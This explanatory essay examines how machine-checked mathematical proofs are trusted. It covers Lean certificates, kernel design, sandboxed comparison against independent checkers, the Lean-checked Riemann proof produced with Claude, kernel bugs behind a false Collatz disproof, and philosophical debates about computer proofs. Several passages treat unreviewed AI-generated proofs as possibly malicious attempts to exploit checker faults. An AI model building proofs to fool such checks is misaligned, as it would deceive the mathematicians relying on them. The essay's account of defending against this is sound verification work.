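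Unlike a PCP, these certificates rely on the assumption that nobody can find one that passes for a false claim. Such certificates exist because the certificates are so short. According to Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, Kilian's method depends on computational assumptions and Micali's on the random-oracle model, which treats the hash function's outputs as truly random. An author with unlimited computing power could cheat either method. An author can also try any number of strings in private, so designers aim for a tiny chance of success per attempt, often around one in 2^128.

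*Verifying computations without reexecuting them* (Walfish and Blumberg) surveys the path from this theory to working systems, which for a long time were too slow to use. Many current systems replace the PCP with other encodings based on polynomials. Cryptographers call the result a SNARK, short for succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge. A SNARK can also be zero-knowledge, meaning it reveals nothing about the hidden proof except that the author has one. PCPs can have a similar property. *Zero-Knowledge PCPs of Quasilinear Size via Locally Simulatable Sheaf Codes* (Gur, Spooner and Zeilberger, 2026) constructs short PCPs that reveal nothing further as long as the reader looks at no more than a set number of places.

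### Certificates for Lean proofs

In *zkPi*, Laufer, Ozdemir and Boneh built the first SNARK for theorems in Lean. Their program turns Lean's rules into equations and produces a certificate of 240 bytes, whatever the theorem. For the pigeonhole principle, the certificate took about four minutes to produce and one second to verify. For a proof that a sorting program is correct, it took 49 minutes to produce, after more than five hours of preparation, and 26 seconds to verify.

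They also tried 2,000 theorems from Lean's libraries on an eight-core computer, with a limit of 30 minutes each. The program succeeded with 57.9% of those from the standard library but only 14.1% of those from mathlib, the main library of mathematics. In most of the mathlib failures, the program ran out of memory, partly because it proved each theorem from first principles instead of building on earlier ones. In others, the theorem used features of Lean that the program didn't support.

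In *microLean and macroLean*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) avoided that second problem by running an existing Lean checker inside a zkVM, a simulated computer that certifies what it has run. They call this system macroLean. They also wrote microLean, a checker for their own simplified language. The table gives their results for the theorem n + m = m + n.

| Method | Time to produce | Time to verify | Size |
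|---|---|---|---|
| Lean, no certificate | – | 2.6 ms | 61 KB |
| microLean, zero-knowledge | 67 s | 576 ms | 3.5 MB |
| macroLean, not zero-knowledge | 120 s | 135 ms | 5.62 MB |
| macroLean, zero-knowledge | 957 s | 276 ms | 4.05 KB |

Verifying the smallest certificate took about a hundred times as long as checking the proof directly. But its size and verification time hardly varied among the three theorems tested, so the certificate should be faster to verify when a proof takes Lean much more than 0.3 seconds to check. Producing the certificate is the greater obstacle, because the 120 seconds in the table are about 46,000 times as long as the direct check. At that ratio, producing a certificate for a proof that Lean checks in an hour would take more than five years on the same machine, although the ratio may change for larger proofs and many machines could share the work.

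*Ix*, software still in development, aims to produce a certificate of about one kilobyte for the whole of mathlib, some two million lines, that anyone can verify in under a tenth of a second. Its developers also want a certificate for Fermat's Last Theorem that fits in the margin where Fermat said he had no room for his proof. His note there takes up 262 bytes, and one common kind of certificate takes 256. The developers were waiting for a complete formal proof of the theorem, which Anthropic finished in September 2026. They still warn against using the software for any purpose.

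Some of these systems have already certified false claims. Google published a certificate that it knew an improved quantum algorithm for breaking a widely used kind of encryption. Wang and colleagues report that the security firm Trail of Bits exploited bugs in Google's code to produce a valid certificate for an even better algorithm, which the firm did not have. The cryptography worked, but the program whose run it certified was faulty. *ZKP Security Tools and Verification* (2026) lists the other parts of a zkVM that must be correct, including the compiler and the equations that describe the simulated computer.

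### Whether machine checking has made PCPs unnecessary

In September 2026, a reader who teaches the PCP theorem wrote that Lean had made it obsolete, at least for checking proofs, in a comment on *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. For published mathematics this is largely right. Anyone who can encode a proof already has a formal version, and a reader with that file can have a computer check every step without worrying about random choices or hash functions. Several groups have checked the Riemann proof in full, so an encoded version would add little to the number theorist's reasons for believing it.

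The remark is less convincing when the reader can't have the file. A company may want to show that its software is safe without revealing the code, or a researcher may want to prove that a security flaw exists without explaining how to exploit it. In these cases the reader can't run Lean on the proof unless the author reveals it.

Certificates can also be worthwhile when very many people need to check the same thing. If producing one takes as much work as 46,000 direct checks, it is wasteful for a theorem with a few hundred careful readers but might be justified for a proof that accompanies software on millions of phones. *Proof verification by polynomial Fingerprinting* (2025) makes a similar case for cryptocurrency payments, where users would accept a small risk of error in return for a fast answer. Certificates could also help when a computation is too long for anyone to repeat. Babai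 and his co-authors hoped that one reliable PC could monitor a "herd of supercomputers", which is something Lean does not do.

Other readers of the blog post worried about bugs in Lean and about theorems whose formal statements are wrong. A certificate removes neither risk, because it shows only that a particular checker accepted a particular statement. It may even make bugs harder to guard against, because a reader who has only the certificate must rely on the checker that the author chose. With the proof file, the reader could run several independently written checkers, which the Lean Kernel Arena ranks primarily by how few invalid proofs they wrongly accept.

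## Complete checking by machine

A reader who has the whole formal proof can have a computer check every step. A program does not tire, so it applies its rules to the last line exactly as it did to the first. If the program is correct, it checks a long proof as reliably as a short one. If it has a fault, it will make the same mistake whenever a proof triggers that fault, so length still matters a little because a longer proof has more chances to trigger one. The number theorist who wants to rely on the Riemann proof therefore needs to worry about whether the program is correct, and the program is much shorter than the 17-million-line proof.

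### From source text to kernel

An author writes a Lean proof as source text, which reads like a mixture of mathematics and programming and omits many details. Lean expands this text into a fully explicit proof, a process called elaboration. For example, Lean determines whether a plus sign means the addition of whole numbers or of complex numbers. Authors also leave small claims to tactics, programs that search for the missing steps.

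Elaboration takes a lot of complicated code, some of which will contain mistakes. A mistake in a tactic can't make an invalid proof pass, because a small program called the kernel checks the finished proof. Suppose a faulty tactic "proves" that 7 is even. By definition, the proof has to supply a whole number k with 7 = 2k. If the tactic supplies 3, the kernel computes 2 × 3 = 6 and rejects the proof. In their MIT lecture notes *Lean*, Freer and Subramanian (2026) describe this design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs.

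The kernel checks only a few kinds of step. In Lean, a proof that A implies B is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Suppose h is a proof that the square of every even number is even, and p is a proof that 6 is even. The author applies h to 6 and p. The kernel puts 6 into the statement of h, which becomes "if 6 is even, then 6² is even". It confirms that p proves exactly "6 is even" and concludes that 6² is even. A long proof contains a huge number of such applications. At the end, the kernel compares the statement it has reached with the declared theorem.

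Lean has three standard axioms, which it accepts without proof. One says that two statements are equal if each implies the other. Another lets the author choose an element from any non-empty collection. The third says that when an author groups objects by some relation, related objects belong to the same group. An author can add further axioms, and can also write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, in which case Lean accepts the unproved statement as an axiom.

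The trusted base of a check is everything that must be correct for the check to show what it seems to show. For a Lean proof, it includes the kernel, the axioms, the computer and the formal statement of the theorem. It excludes the tactics and the author's reasoning, however long that is. The same kernel checks every Lean proof, so inspecting it gives people more reason to trust all of them.

### Lean's ladder of checks

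How much checking a proof needs depends on its author. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are designed to trick the reader or the software. It classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious and sets out four checks of increasing strength.

| Check | What it rules out | What the reader still trusts |
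|---|---|---|
| Double check marks in the editor | Gaps in this theorem's own proof, and honest faults in tactics | Everything the file imports |
| List of axioms | Gaps and extra assumptions anywhere behind the theorem | The honesty of the imported files' authors |
| lean4checker | Theorems that bypassed the kernel | That no author attacked the computer or the stored files |
| comparator with external checkers | Malicious code, and faults that only some of the checkers have | Five assumptions about the tools and the statement |

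The check marks appear as soon as the kernel accepts a proof of the theorem, even if an imported theorem has a "sorry" in its proof. The reader should therefore also ask for the list of axioms. If the list contains only the three standard ones, every part of the argument is complete.

Some proofs use compiled code to run a long calculation and accept the answer without having the kernel repeat the work. Trusting such a proof means trusting the compiler too, and external checkers can't check the proof. These calculations also appear in the proof's list of axioms.

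A Lean file can run its own code, so an author could use that code to add a theorem that the kernel never checked. The program lean4checker reads the stored proofs and checks them with the kernel. It assumes that the stored files have the right format and that the author's code hasn't already taken over the computer.

Comparator removes these two assumptions. The reader states the theorem she wants proved in her own file, called the challenge. Comparator processes the author's files in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, and exports the proof as plain data. Outside the sandbox, it compares the proved statement with the challenge and sends the data to Lean's kernel, an independent checker, or both.

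Five assumptions remain even then. Lean's logic must be sound, meaning that its rules never derive a false conclusion from true premises. The sandbox and comparator must both work correctly, and no fault or combination of faults can let the same invalid proof pass every checker. The challenge must also state the theorem the reader has in mind.

Many AI-generated proofs haven't been through all of this. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to interpret claims of machine checking, lists four questions to ask about AI-generated code. It noted on 12 November that nobody had yet systematically asked them about the OpenAI papers that came with Lean code. The Riemann proof appeared eight days later, and its checkers used the same four questions.

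### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge began serious work on the hypothesis with Claude on 6 October 2026 and had a proof by the middle of November, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*. He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that Stepanov's argument uses a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced it with a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be.

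On 20 November he released 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof. They said that the statement was correct, that the files compiled and proved it, and that the proof was valid.

The statement comes from the library Mathlib. In ordinary notation it reads:

for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s is not −2, −4, −6, …, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2

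The hypothesis has always excluded the numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on, which are well-understood zeros of the zeta function. The formal statement also excludes s = 1 because the zeta function is infinite there, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described this statement more than a year before the proof, so nobody could have shaped it to suit Alpöge's argument. The same paper presented a formal proof of a classical theorem on prime numbers by Dirichlet. The library's proofs of known results about the zeta function are further evidence that its definition is correct, because a wrong definition would probably have made them fail.

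The community wrote a challenge file that contained the statement and imported only Mathlib. Comparator and a second program both confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched that statement. The file also covers four other theorems, including a generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function.

Much of the checking is on record in a log by Andrew Sutherland. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, lists these results for 20 November:

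| Check | Finished (UTC) | Running time, where given |
|---|---|---|
| Compilation of all files | 16:43 | – |
| Lean's kernel, file by file | about 18:17 | – |
| nanoda, on the complete exported proof | 19:05 | 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| con-leche, on the complete exported proof | 21:19 | 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| lean4lean, file by file | about 21:55 | – |
| Lean's kernel, on the complete exported proof | still running at 22:05 | – |

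Nanoda, con-leche and lean4lean are independent checkers. All the finished checks succeeded, and the five theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Lean4lean initially stopped at five files because it reached its step limit, and accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. Older versions of con-leche and a related checker, con-ron, declined the proof because it contains a kind of definition they didn't support, not because they found an error. A newer version of con-leche accepted the proof.

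Lean's own kernel uses a single thread and is much slower on the complete export. The communities' statement of 21 November lists it among the programs that had checked the export, but ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that Sutherland's run was still unfinished the next day. Someone else may have finished sooner. This discrepancy matters little, because the same kernel had already accepted every file separately and other programs had accepted the whole export.

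Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the main checks on his university's computers and had the same results by 21 November. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein 2026) also describes his check of the 76,000-line version, which Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic wrote with Claude. Six kernels accepted that version on 26 November, after a five-hour run. He couldn't use comparator's sandbox on his computers, but Sutherland's runs inside one gave the same result. The acceptance of the rewritten version adds some evidence for the original proof, since any trick in the original would have had to survive a thorough rewriting. The evidence would be stronger if people outside Anthropic had done the rewriting.

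Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false theorem. The Lean developer Joachim Breitner created con-leche after a series of faults in other checkers. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), he recalls asking Claude on 30 July for a checker that would justify each of its steps in set theory. That version was too slow, but the work led to con-leche. Mario Carneiro's earlier project, *Lean4Lean* (2024), proved parts of a checker correct and found a soundness bug in the process.

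A correctness proof of this kind needs an assumption from beyond Lean's own logic because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Lean can't prove its logic consistent if it is consistent. The proofs for con-leche and con-ron therefore rely on set theory, which most mathematicians already accept. If set theory is sound, the proofs rule out a flaw in Lean's logic as the reason these two checkers accepted the Riemann proof.

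Human readers need much longer than a machine to check a proof. Hours after Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University announced a 900-page draft proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had written it without AI. According to Understanding AI, Masullo had shared his work with other mathematicians months earlier but hadn't finished writing it up, and mathematicians are still working through it. If the proof is correct, it will be a separate reason to believe the hypothesis, but it won't show whether Alpöge's code is valid.

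### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

In July 2026, four months before the Riemann proof, Lean's kernel accepted an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The disproof relied on a fault in the kernel, but an older version of nanoda also accepted it.

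The kernel had not fully checked one complicated kind of definition. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026), Ramana Kumar discovered the fault, Kiran Gopinathan reported it, and the release of 28 July fixed it. Exploiting the fault could make the kernel accept any statement, so the same trick would have "proved" the conjecture just as easily.

Comparator offered no protection when it ran only the faulty kernel. Nanoda didn't have the same fault, but it had an unrelated one, which its developers had fixed shortly before. Kumar showed that one proof could exploit both faults, so a reader who ran both programs but hadn't updated nanoda would have seen two independent checkers accept a false theorem.

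Just before this, Patrick Hulin had found another kernel fault with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. It let malicious code running alongside the kernel make a false theorem appear proved. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026) records the fix. The fault didn't affect Comparator, because Comparator keeps such code away from the kernel.

Faults of this kind had been rare for years. Breitner attributes the sudden run of discoveries in 2026 to AI models that had become very good at finding bugs, in Lean and in other proof assistants. Researchers found seven faults in Rocq with AI help. Breitner says he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to.

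These cases are a reason to use current versions of several checkers and to be especially careful with proofs from an author who might cheat. They give much less reason to doubt existing proofs written in good faith, because an honest author is unlikely to rely on such a fault by accident, and anyone can recheck an old proof with the repaired kernel. The Riemann proof came out after both repairs, and Sutherland compiled it with Lean 4.33.1, which was also released after them.

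### What agreement among checkers is worth

Suppose the proof in a file is invalid because its author made an honest mistake, and each checker has a 1% chance of a fault that makes it accept this file. If the faults are independent, the probability that m checkers all accept the file is 0.01^m, which is one in a million for three checkers.

The checkers may also share a fault, just as referees can share a blind spot. For example, they all follow the same description of Lean's logic, so a mistake in that description would affect every ordinary checker. If a shared fault lets the file through with probability b, the chance that all the checkers accept it is at least b, however many there are.

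An author who looks for faults in the checkers is far more dangerous than one who makes an honest mistake, because he can build the proof around a fault instead of hitting one by luck. He doesn't need the same fault in every checker, as Kumar demonstrated. The table compares the three situations, with a 30% chance that he finds a usable fault in each program and b at 0.1%. All these figures are assumptions.

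| Checkers | Honest mistake, independent faults | Honest mistake, 0.1% shared fault | Author who looks for faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 91 | 30% |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 909 | 9% |
| 3 | 1 in a million | 1 in 999 | 2.7% |
| 6 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 1,000 | 0.07% |

The last column is probably too optimistic, because an author who can find a fault in one checker is more likely to find one in the next. Suppose there is a 10% chance that he is an expert who fools each checker with probability 90%, and that otherwise he fools each with probability 23%. His average chance against a single checker is still about 30%, but his chance of fooling all six rises from 0.07% to about 5%.

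A checker with a correctness proof helps most against an author who is trying to fool a group of checkers. He can no longer look for faults in its code and has to attack something outside the proof, such as the compiler, the computer or the wording of the correctness theorem. If he has a 1% chance of succeeding, his chance of fooling every checker in the group is at most 1%, however skilled he is at fooling the others.

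How much agreement the number theorist needs among checkers depends on how likely she thought the proof was to be valid before they ran. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that people claim proofs of the hypothesis every year and that almost all are wrong. If she starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 that a claimed proof is valid, acceptance by three checkers with a 0.1% chance of a shared fault raises them only to about even, and further checkers hardly help. But her starting odds should be better in this case, because the usual failed claim is an informal paper by someone who has never had a complete formal proof accepted by any checker.

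The exported proof will remain available, so people can also run it through checkers that don't exist yet. Sutherland published its hash, so anyone can tell whether a copy is unaltered. The author can't have searched future checkers for faults before he released his proof, so their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement from another program he could have studied.

### Misstated theorems

A reader can misunderstand what a proof establishes even when every checker has correctly accepted it. In 2025, Lean users examined a development with a theorem called "RH", for Riemann hypothesis. According to a thread in the Zulip Chat Archive, the theorem is mathematically trivial and applies only to functions with a certain symmetry between their values at s and 1 − s. Despite its name, it therefore doesn't apply to the zeta function, which lacks that symmetry. For instance, the zeta function is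 0 at −2 and about 1.202 at 3, which is 1 − (−2).

The thread also disproves a formula about powers of complex numbers, |z^s| = |z|^(real part of s). If z and s are both the imaginary unit i, the left side is about 0.208 and the right side is 1. A development that took this formula as an axiom would prove nothing, but the formula would appear in its list of axioms. The wrong symmetry in the "RH" theorem would not appear in such a list, because it is a condition written into the theorem and not an axiom, so a reader has to notice it in the theorem's statement.

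The prose that describes a formal theorem can also misstate it. In *The Footprint Moved*, the small website Artificial Wasteland audited its own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file, but thirteen statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved.

One remedy is to read the statement and all the definitions it depends on. Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis fits on one line, though the definition of the zeta function behind it is longer. Another is to derive known consequences, since a misstated theorem will often fail to yield them. HeadTopics reports that Sutherland also checked whether Alpöge's theorem yields other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis.

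The number theorist also has to compare the formal theorem with the assumption in her own paper. If she assumed the original hypothesis, or the generalised one for Dirichlet L-functions, she can now drop the assumption. But "generalised Riemann hypothesis" can also refer to larger families of functions, and menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann* points out that the proof doesn't cover all of them. If her paper needs a family that the proof doesn't cover, her result is still conditional.

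### The testimony that remains

Someone who hasn't run the programs has to take other people's word that experts read the statement, that the checks took place as reported, and that the tools are reliable.

The Lean and Mathlib communities say that experts in Lean and number theory carefully vetted the statement. A reader who knows some complex analysis can confirm much of this herself. She will probably find it harder to judge whether Mathlib's definition of the zeta function is right, and may prefer to rely on Loeffler and Stoll and on the many people who have used the library since.

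Dozens of people reported that they had compiled the code and obtained the same export file, so a random computer error is unlikely to explain the result. For the reports to be false, many people would have to be lying or have all made the same mistake. Many of them may have relied on Claude, which also helped find the proof. Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Both published their logs, and Rubinstein published his scripts, so other people can repeat the checks without Claude.

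News reports are a weaker source than the logs. ENTER.CO wrote that nanoda, like con-leche, comes with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem, but in their statement, the communities say this only of con-leche and con-ron. A reader who believed the article would wrongly count nanoda as a verified checker.

With little effort by the standards of mathematics, the number theorist can run a check herself instead of relying on testimony about the checks. She can download the exported proof, which is 7.7 gigabytes compressed, and confirm its hash. Sutherland gives the commands for con-leche, which takes about two minutes to build and needs about 50 gigabytes of memory. On a machine like his, with 64 threads, con-leche then checks the whole proof and compares the five theorems with the challenge in less than four minutes.

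She would still be trusting Breitner, or people who have studied his work, about what con-leche's correctness theorem means. The theorem is about type theory and set theory, which few number theorists know well. But it is far shorter than the Riemann proof, and once specialists have examined it, their judgement applies to every other proof that con-leche checks.

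## Whether unread proofs give mathematical knowledge

A number theorist who has run con-leche on the Riemann proof has excellent reasons to believe the hypothesis, but it is less clear whether she knows it in the way mathematicians traditionally know theorems. Many philosophers have held that mathematical knowledge is a priori, meaning that its justification does not appeal to experience, and she seems to rely on people's experience of computers. Mathematicians also refuse to count evidence as proof if it has a known chance of error, however small, which would rule out the random checks of a PCP.

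### The four-colour proof of 1976

In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois solved the four-colour problem, which dates from 1852. Wilson (2016), in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*, calls their proof controversial because it made substantial use of a computer.

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose that some maps need five colours, and take one with as few regions as possible, so that four colours are enough for every smaller map. If this map had a region with only three neighbours, one could shrink it away, colour the rest with four colours, and then put it back in a colour that none of its neighbours has. The map would then need only four colours. Mathematicians call an arrangement of regions reducible if an argument of this kind shows that it can't occur in the smallest five-colour map. To prove the theorem, one needs a list of reducible arrangements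 such that every map contains at least one.

Kempe's list had four cases, and his argument failed for one of them, a region with five neighbours. Appel and Haken needed a far longer list, with 1,834 cases according to Duede and Davey (2025) in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*. A computer showed that these cases were reducible, and nobody could repeat all its calculations by hand in a lifetime.

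Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, retell Appel's memory of an early talk on the four-color proof. People over forty in the audience could not believe that a proof by computer was correct, while those under forty could not believe that a proof with 700 pages of hand calculations was correct. In the 1980s a student, Ulrich Schmidt, found an error in the details. Appel and Haken had a routine for correcting such errors, and they judged that this one did not affect the result.

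### Tymoczko's argument

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the theorem was the first in mathematics that people knew only through experience. His argument has four premises:

1. A traditional proof is convincing, can be written as a formal proof, and is surveyable, so that a person can go through all of it.
2. Nobody can survey the four-colour proof, because checking the computer's part by hand would take more than a lifetime.
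3. Mathematicians accept the computer's part because they believe that carefully written programs reliably give true results, and they believe this because of experience with computers.
4. If the justification for a theorem depends on experience, people do not know the theorem a priori.

Tymoczko concluded that an experiment fills a gap in the proof, and that anyone who accepts it as a proof has therefore changed what the word means. He also thought mathematics could no longer claim to be more certain than any natural science.

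Secco and Pereira object that Tymoczko uses "survey" in two senses, sometimes for taking in a proof as a whole and sometimes for checking each step. They borrow a distinction from the philosopher O. Bradley Bassler. A proof is globally surveyable if a person can see that its steps are enough to prove the theorem, and locally surveyable if a person can check them all. A mathematician can see why Appel and Haken's cases would be enough if every one were reducible, so their proof lacks only local surveyability.

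Paul Teller attacked the first premise. If a student can't follow a professor's proof, the student may reasonably wonder whether it is correct, but that doesn't make it a different kind of proof. Teller thought the same was true when no mathematician can follow a computer's proof. This answers the charge that the word "proof" has changed its meaning, but it doesn't show that the theorem is known a priori, since people could still depend on experience to find out that the proof is correct.

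Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker accepted that the computer's part of the proof of the four-colour theorem rests on empirical evidence, but denied that this was new. Someone who does a long calculation on paper relies on having copied the figures correctly and on the written figures not changing. If that makes her justification empirical, then much of traditional mathematics was empirical long before 1976. Their reply extends Tymoczko's conclusion to many other theorems, which makes the four-colour theorem less special.

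The logician Dag Prawitz agreed that people know the theorem only through experience, but did not think this made it less certain. A computer's report that it has found a proof can deserve more trust than a mathematician's. So the number theorist can decide how confident to be in the Riemann hypothesis without first settling whether her belief is a priori.

### Whether trust in a machine can be a priori

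Tyler Burge's reply to Tymoczko starts with the role of memory. In *Content Preservation* (1993), he agrees with Descartes that someone who follows a long deduction and only remembers its earlier steps can still know the conclusion a priori. Suppose a mathematician proves a lemma on Monday and uses it on Tuesday. Her reason for believing it on Tuesday is still Monday's proof, not an argument that the lemma is probably true because she remembers proving it and her memory is usually right. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, Burge calls this purely preservative memory, because it keeps a result available together with its justification. Without it, he argues, nobody could reason over any length of time.

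In 1998 Burge extended the argument to computers. Duede and Davey, who defend this extension, describe Appel and Haken's program as doing what the two men would have done, only faster and without tiring. On this view the program is a resource for reasoning, as memory is, and its users may believe its output unless they have reason to suspect a fault. The users infer the theorem from the reasoning the computer has done for them, without using the reliability of computers as a premise. Testing the program beforehand shows that it can do this reasoning, but the test results aren't part of the proof either.

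Burge had made a similar claim about testimony. He held that a person may normally accept what others tell her, because speech is a sign of thought, thought is a sign of a rational source, and rational sources can be relied on to present the truth. He also held that belief based on testimony could sometimes be purely a priori. According to the encyclopedia, by 2013 he considered this second claim a serious mistake, because a hearer has to perceive the words, which makes her justification at least slightly empirical. This objection seems to apply to a computer's output too, since a person has to see it on a screen or on paper, but it does not affect Burge's account of memory.

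Konstantine Arkoudas and Selmer Bringsjord reached a conclusion similar to Burge's early one by distinguishing finding a proof from checking it. Readers of Appel and Haken's proof of the four-color theorem had to trust large programs written for that one problem. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the theorem in Coq, and its readers need to trust only Coq's kernel. Arkoudas and Bringsjord argued that the justification such a proof gives does not differ fundamentally from that of a surveyable proof, so one can sensibly call it a priori. But Tymoczko could still say that readers trust the kernel, and the computer it runs on, because of experience.

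### Opaque AI and transparent checkers

Burge's argument about computers requires that the machine reason as its users would. Duede and Davey ask what happens when nobody understands how a machine reaches its answer, as with modern AI models. They imagine a neural network that has learned from examples to tell which graphs can be coloured with four colours. It makes no mistakes in tests, then classifies all of Appel and Haken's 1,834 cases as colourable. This simplifies the original task, which was to show that the cases are reducible. The network's users know how it was trained but not how it classifies a particular graph. Its record gives them good inductive evidence for the theorem, just as a thermometer's record gives reason to trust its readings, but the network hasn't done their reasoning for them.

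An opaque system can still produce a result that people can check. In 2023 researchers used a language model to find a set of 512 strings, each made of eight digits from 0 to 2, in which no three different strings add up to zero modulo 3 in every position. The largest such set known before had 496 strings. A mathematician can confirm that the new set has this property without knowing how the model found it.

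Duede and Davey propose running a transparent proof checker on formal proofs that are too long for anyone to read. They call a program transparent if its users understand both its method and how its code carries out that method. Users of such a checker could, for example, say at any moment which inference it is examining. Duede and Davey conclude that someone who runs the checker can know the theorem a priori, even if an opaque model found the proof and no person could survey it.

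The Riemann proof fits this description fairly well, since Claude is opaque and the checkers are small programs with published code. But a program is transparent only to people who understand it. Con-leche is transparent to its developers, but probably not to a number theorist who runs it without knowing how it works. If she has only read that the checkers accepted the proof, she is relying on testimony, which even Burge now considers partly empirical.

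Burge's permission to trust a machine also lapses when someone has a reason to doubt the machine. Anyone who knows about the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture has such a reason, and she can learn only from experience that the developers have since fixed the fault. A defender of Burge could answer that this information removes a doubt without becoming part of her justification. Similarly, a mathematician who fears that she had a fever when she proved a lemma might look up her temperature that day, but the thermometer reading would not become a step in her proof.

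### The Miller–Rabin test

The second dispute is about evidence whose chance of error is known and can be made as small as one likes. Philosophers usually discuss it using the Miller–Rabin test for prime numbers, which Gary Miller and Michael Rabin developed between 1976 and 1980. The test looks for a witness, a number that can be used to prove that the number being tested is composite, meaning that it has factors other than 1 and itself.

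To test 91, one picks a number b from 1 to 90 at random, raises it to the power 45, which is half of 90, and divides by 91. If 91 were prime, the remainder would have to be 1 or 90. This follows from two facts about any prime p. If p does not divide b, then b^(p − 1) leaves the remainder 1, and the only remainders whose squares leave 1 are 1 and p − 1. With b = 2 the remainder is 57, so 2 is a witness and 91 is certainly composite. With b = 10 the remainder is 90, so 10 reveals nothing. (If p − 1 can be halved more than once, the test looks at several powers.)

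Of the 90 possible choices, 18 fail to show that 91 is composite, so a single random trial misses it with probability 1/5. Rabin proved that this probability is at most 1/4 for every composite number, so the chance that a composite number passes k independent trials is at most 1/4^k. Mathematicians use the test to choose primes for encryption. But *What Do Mathematicians Want?* (Fallis 2002) points out that a number is added to the list of the largest known primes only if there is a deductive proof that it is prime.

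### Fallis's challenge

Fallis asks what mathematicians gain, as seekers of knowledge, by refusing to count such a test as proof. His argument has two premises:

1. The refusal is reasonable only if it serves some goal to do with knowledge, such as avoiding error.
2. For each goal that anyone has suggested, either mathematicians accept deductive proofs that fail to meet it or the goal itself has no clear point.

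He concludes that nobody has yet given a satisfactory reason for the refusal.

The most obvious goal is to avoid error. Mathematicians accept trial division, which means dividing a number by every integer from 2 up to its square root, as a proof that the number is prime. Suppose someone tests a number close to a trillion this way and one division in a million goes wrong. A composite number of that size may have only one prime factor below a million, so there is about a one in a million risk that a slip at that division will make it look prime. Twenty rounds of the Miller–Rabin test leave a risk of less than one in a trillion, even with the same rate of slips, as long as slips in different rounds are independent. This is because a composite number would have to pass every round. A faster deductive test appeared in 2002, but Fallis replies that trial division still counts as proof, so a concern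 for reliability can't explain the refusal to accept Miller–Rabin as proof.

Mathematicians might instead care about being able to find errors later, as they can by going back over a deductive proof. But Fallis mentions two groups of topologists whose proofs reached contradictory results, and other mathematicians who examined both proofs carefully could not find the mistake in either. Someone who doubts a Miller–Rabin result can try more random numbers, and if the number being tested is composite, she will very probably find a witness soon.

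Mathematicians don't always require understanding either, since they accept trial division as proof that a number is prime even though it doesn't explain why. A more promising distinction is that a deductive proof can't mislead anyone who makes no mistakes, whereas the Miller–Rabin test can fail through bad luck alone. But published proofs have gaps, and a reader who accepts an omitted step hasn't carried it out. Fallis also doubts that it matters whether an error comes from bad luck or carelessness if the total risk is smaller with the random test.

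One could answer that mathematicians value deduction for its own sake. Fallis grants that this would explain the refusal, but he had hoped to learn what they gain by it.

### Whether a reader can take over the proof

Easwaran accepts Fallis's points about individual mathematicians and looks for a benefit to the community. He calls a proof transferable if a relevant expert will become convinced of its conclusion just by considering its steps, without trusting whoever produced it. A published proof with gaps can still be transferable, because experts can fill the gaps or see that the steps follow. When all proofs are transferable, nobody has special authority, and later mathematicians with stricter standards can find old mistakes.

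The record of a Miller–Rabin primality test doesn't let a reader check how the author chose the numbers he tried. Suppose an author claims that 91 is prime and reports that it passed the test with 9, 10, 12, 16 and 17. A reader can repeat the calculations and confirm that 91 passes with all five. If the author chose the numbers at random, a composite number had at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing. But 91 is composite, and these five are among the 18 numbers with which it passes. An author who wanted to mislead could have picked them for that reason.

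A fixed public list of test numbers, such as successive digits of π, would stop the author from choosing numbers to suit his claim. Easwaran replies that the author may still be able to choose a claim that passes with the listed numbers. If his theorem needs only some prime from a large set, he can search the set for a composite number that happens to pass.

Jackson (2009), in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, answers that readers can choose the random numbers themselves. An author can state that 2^6,972,593 − 1 is prime and add that readers can confirm it with the Miller–Rabin test. Readers then don't need to verify what the author did on his own computer, which is a historical detail, like a remark that he first proved a lemma in another way.

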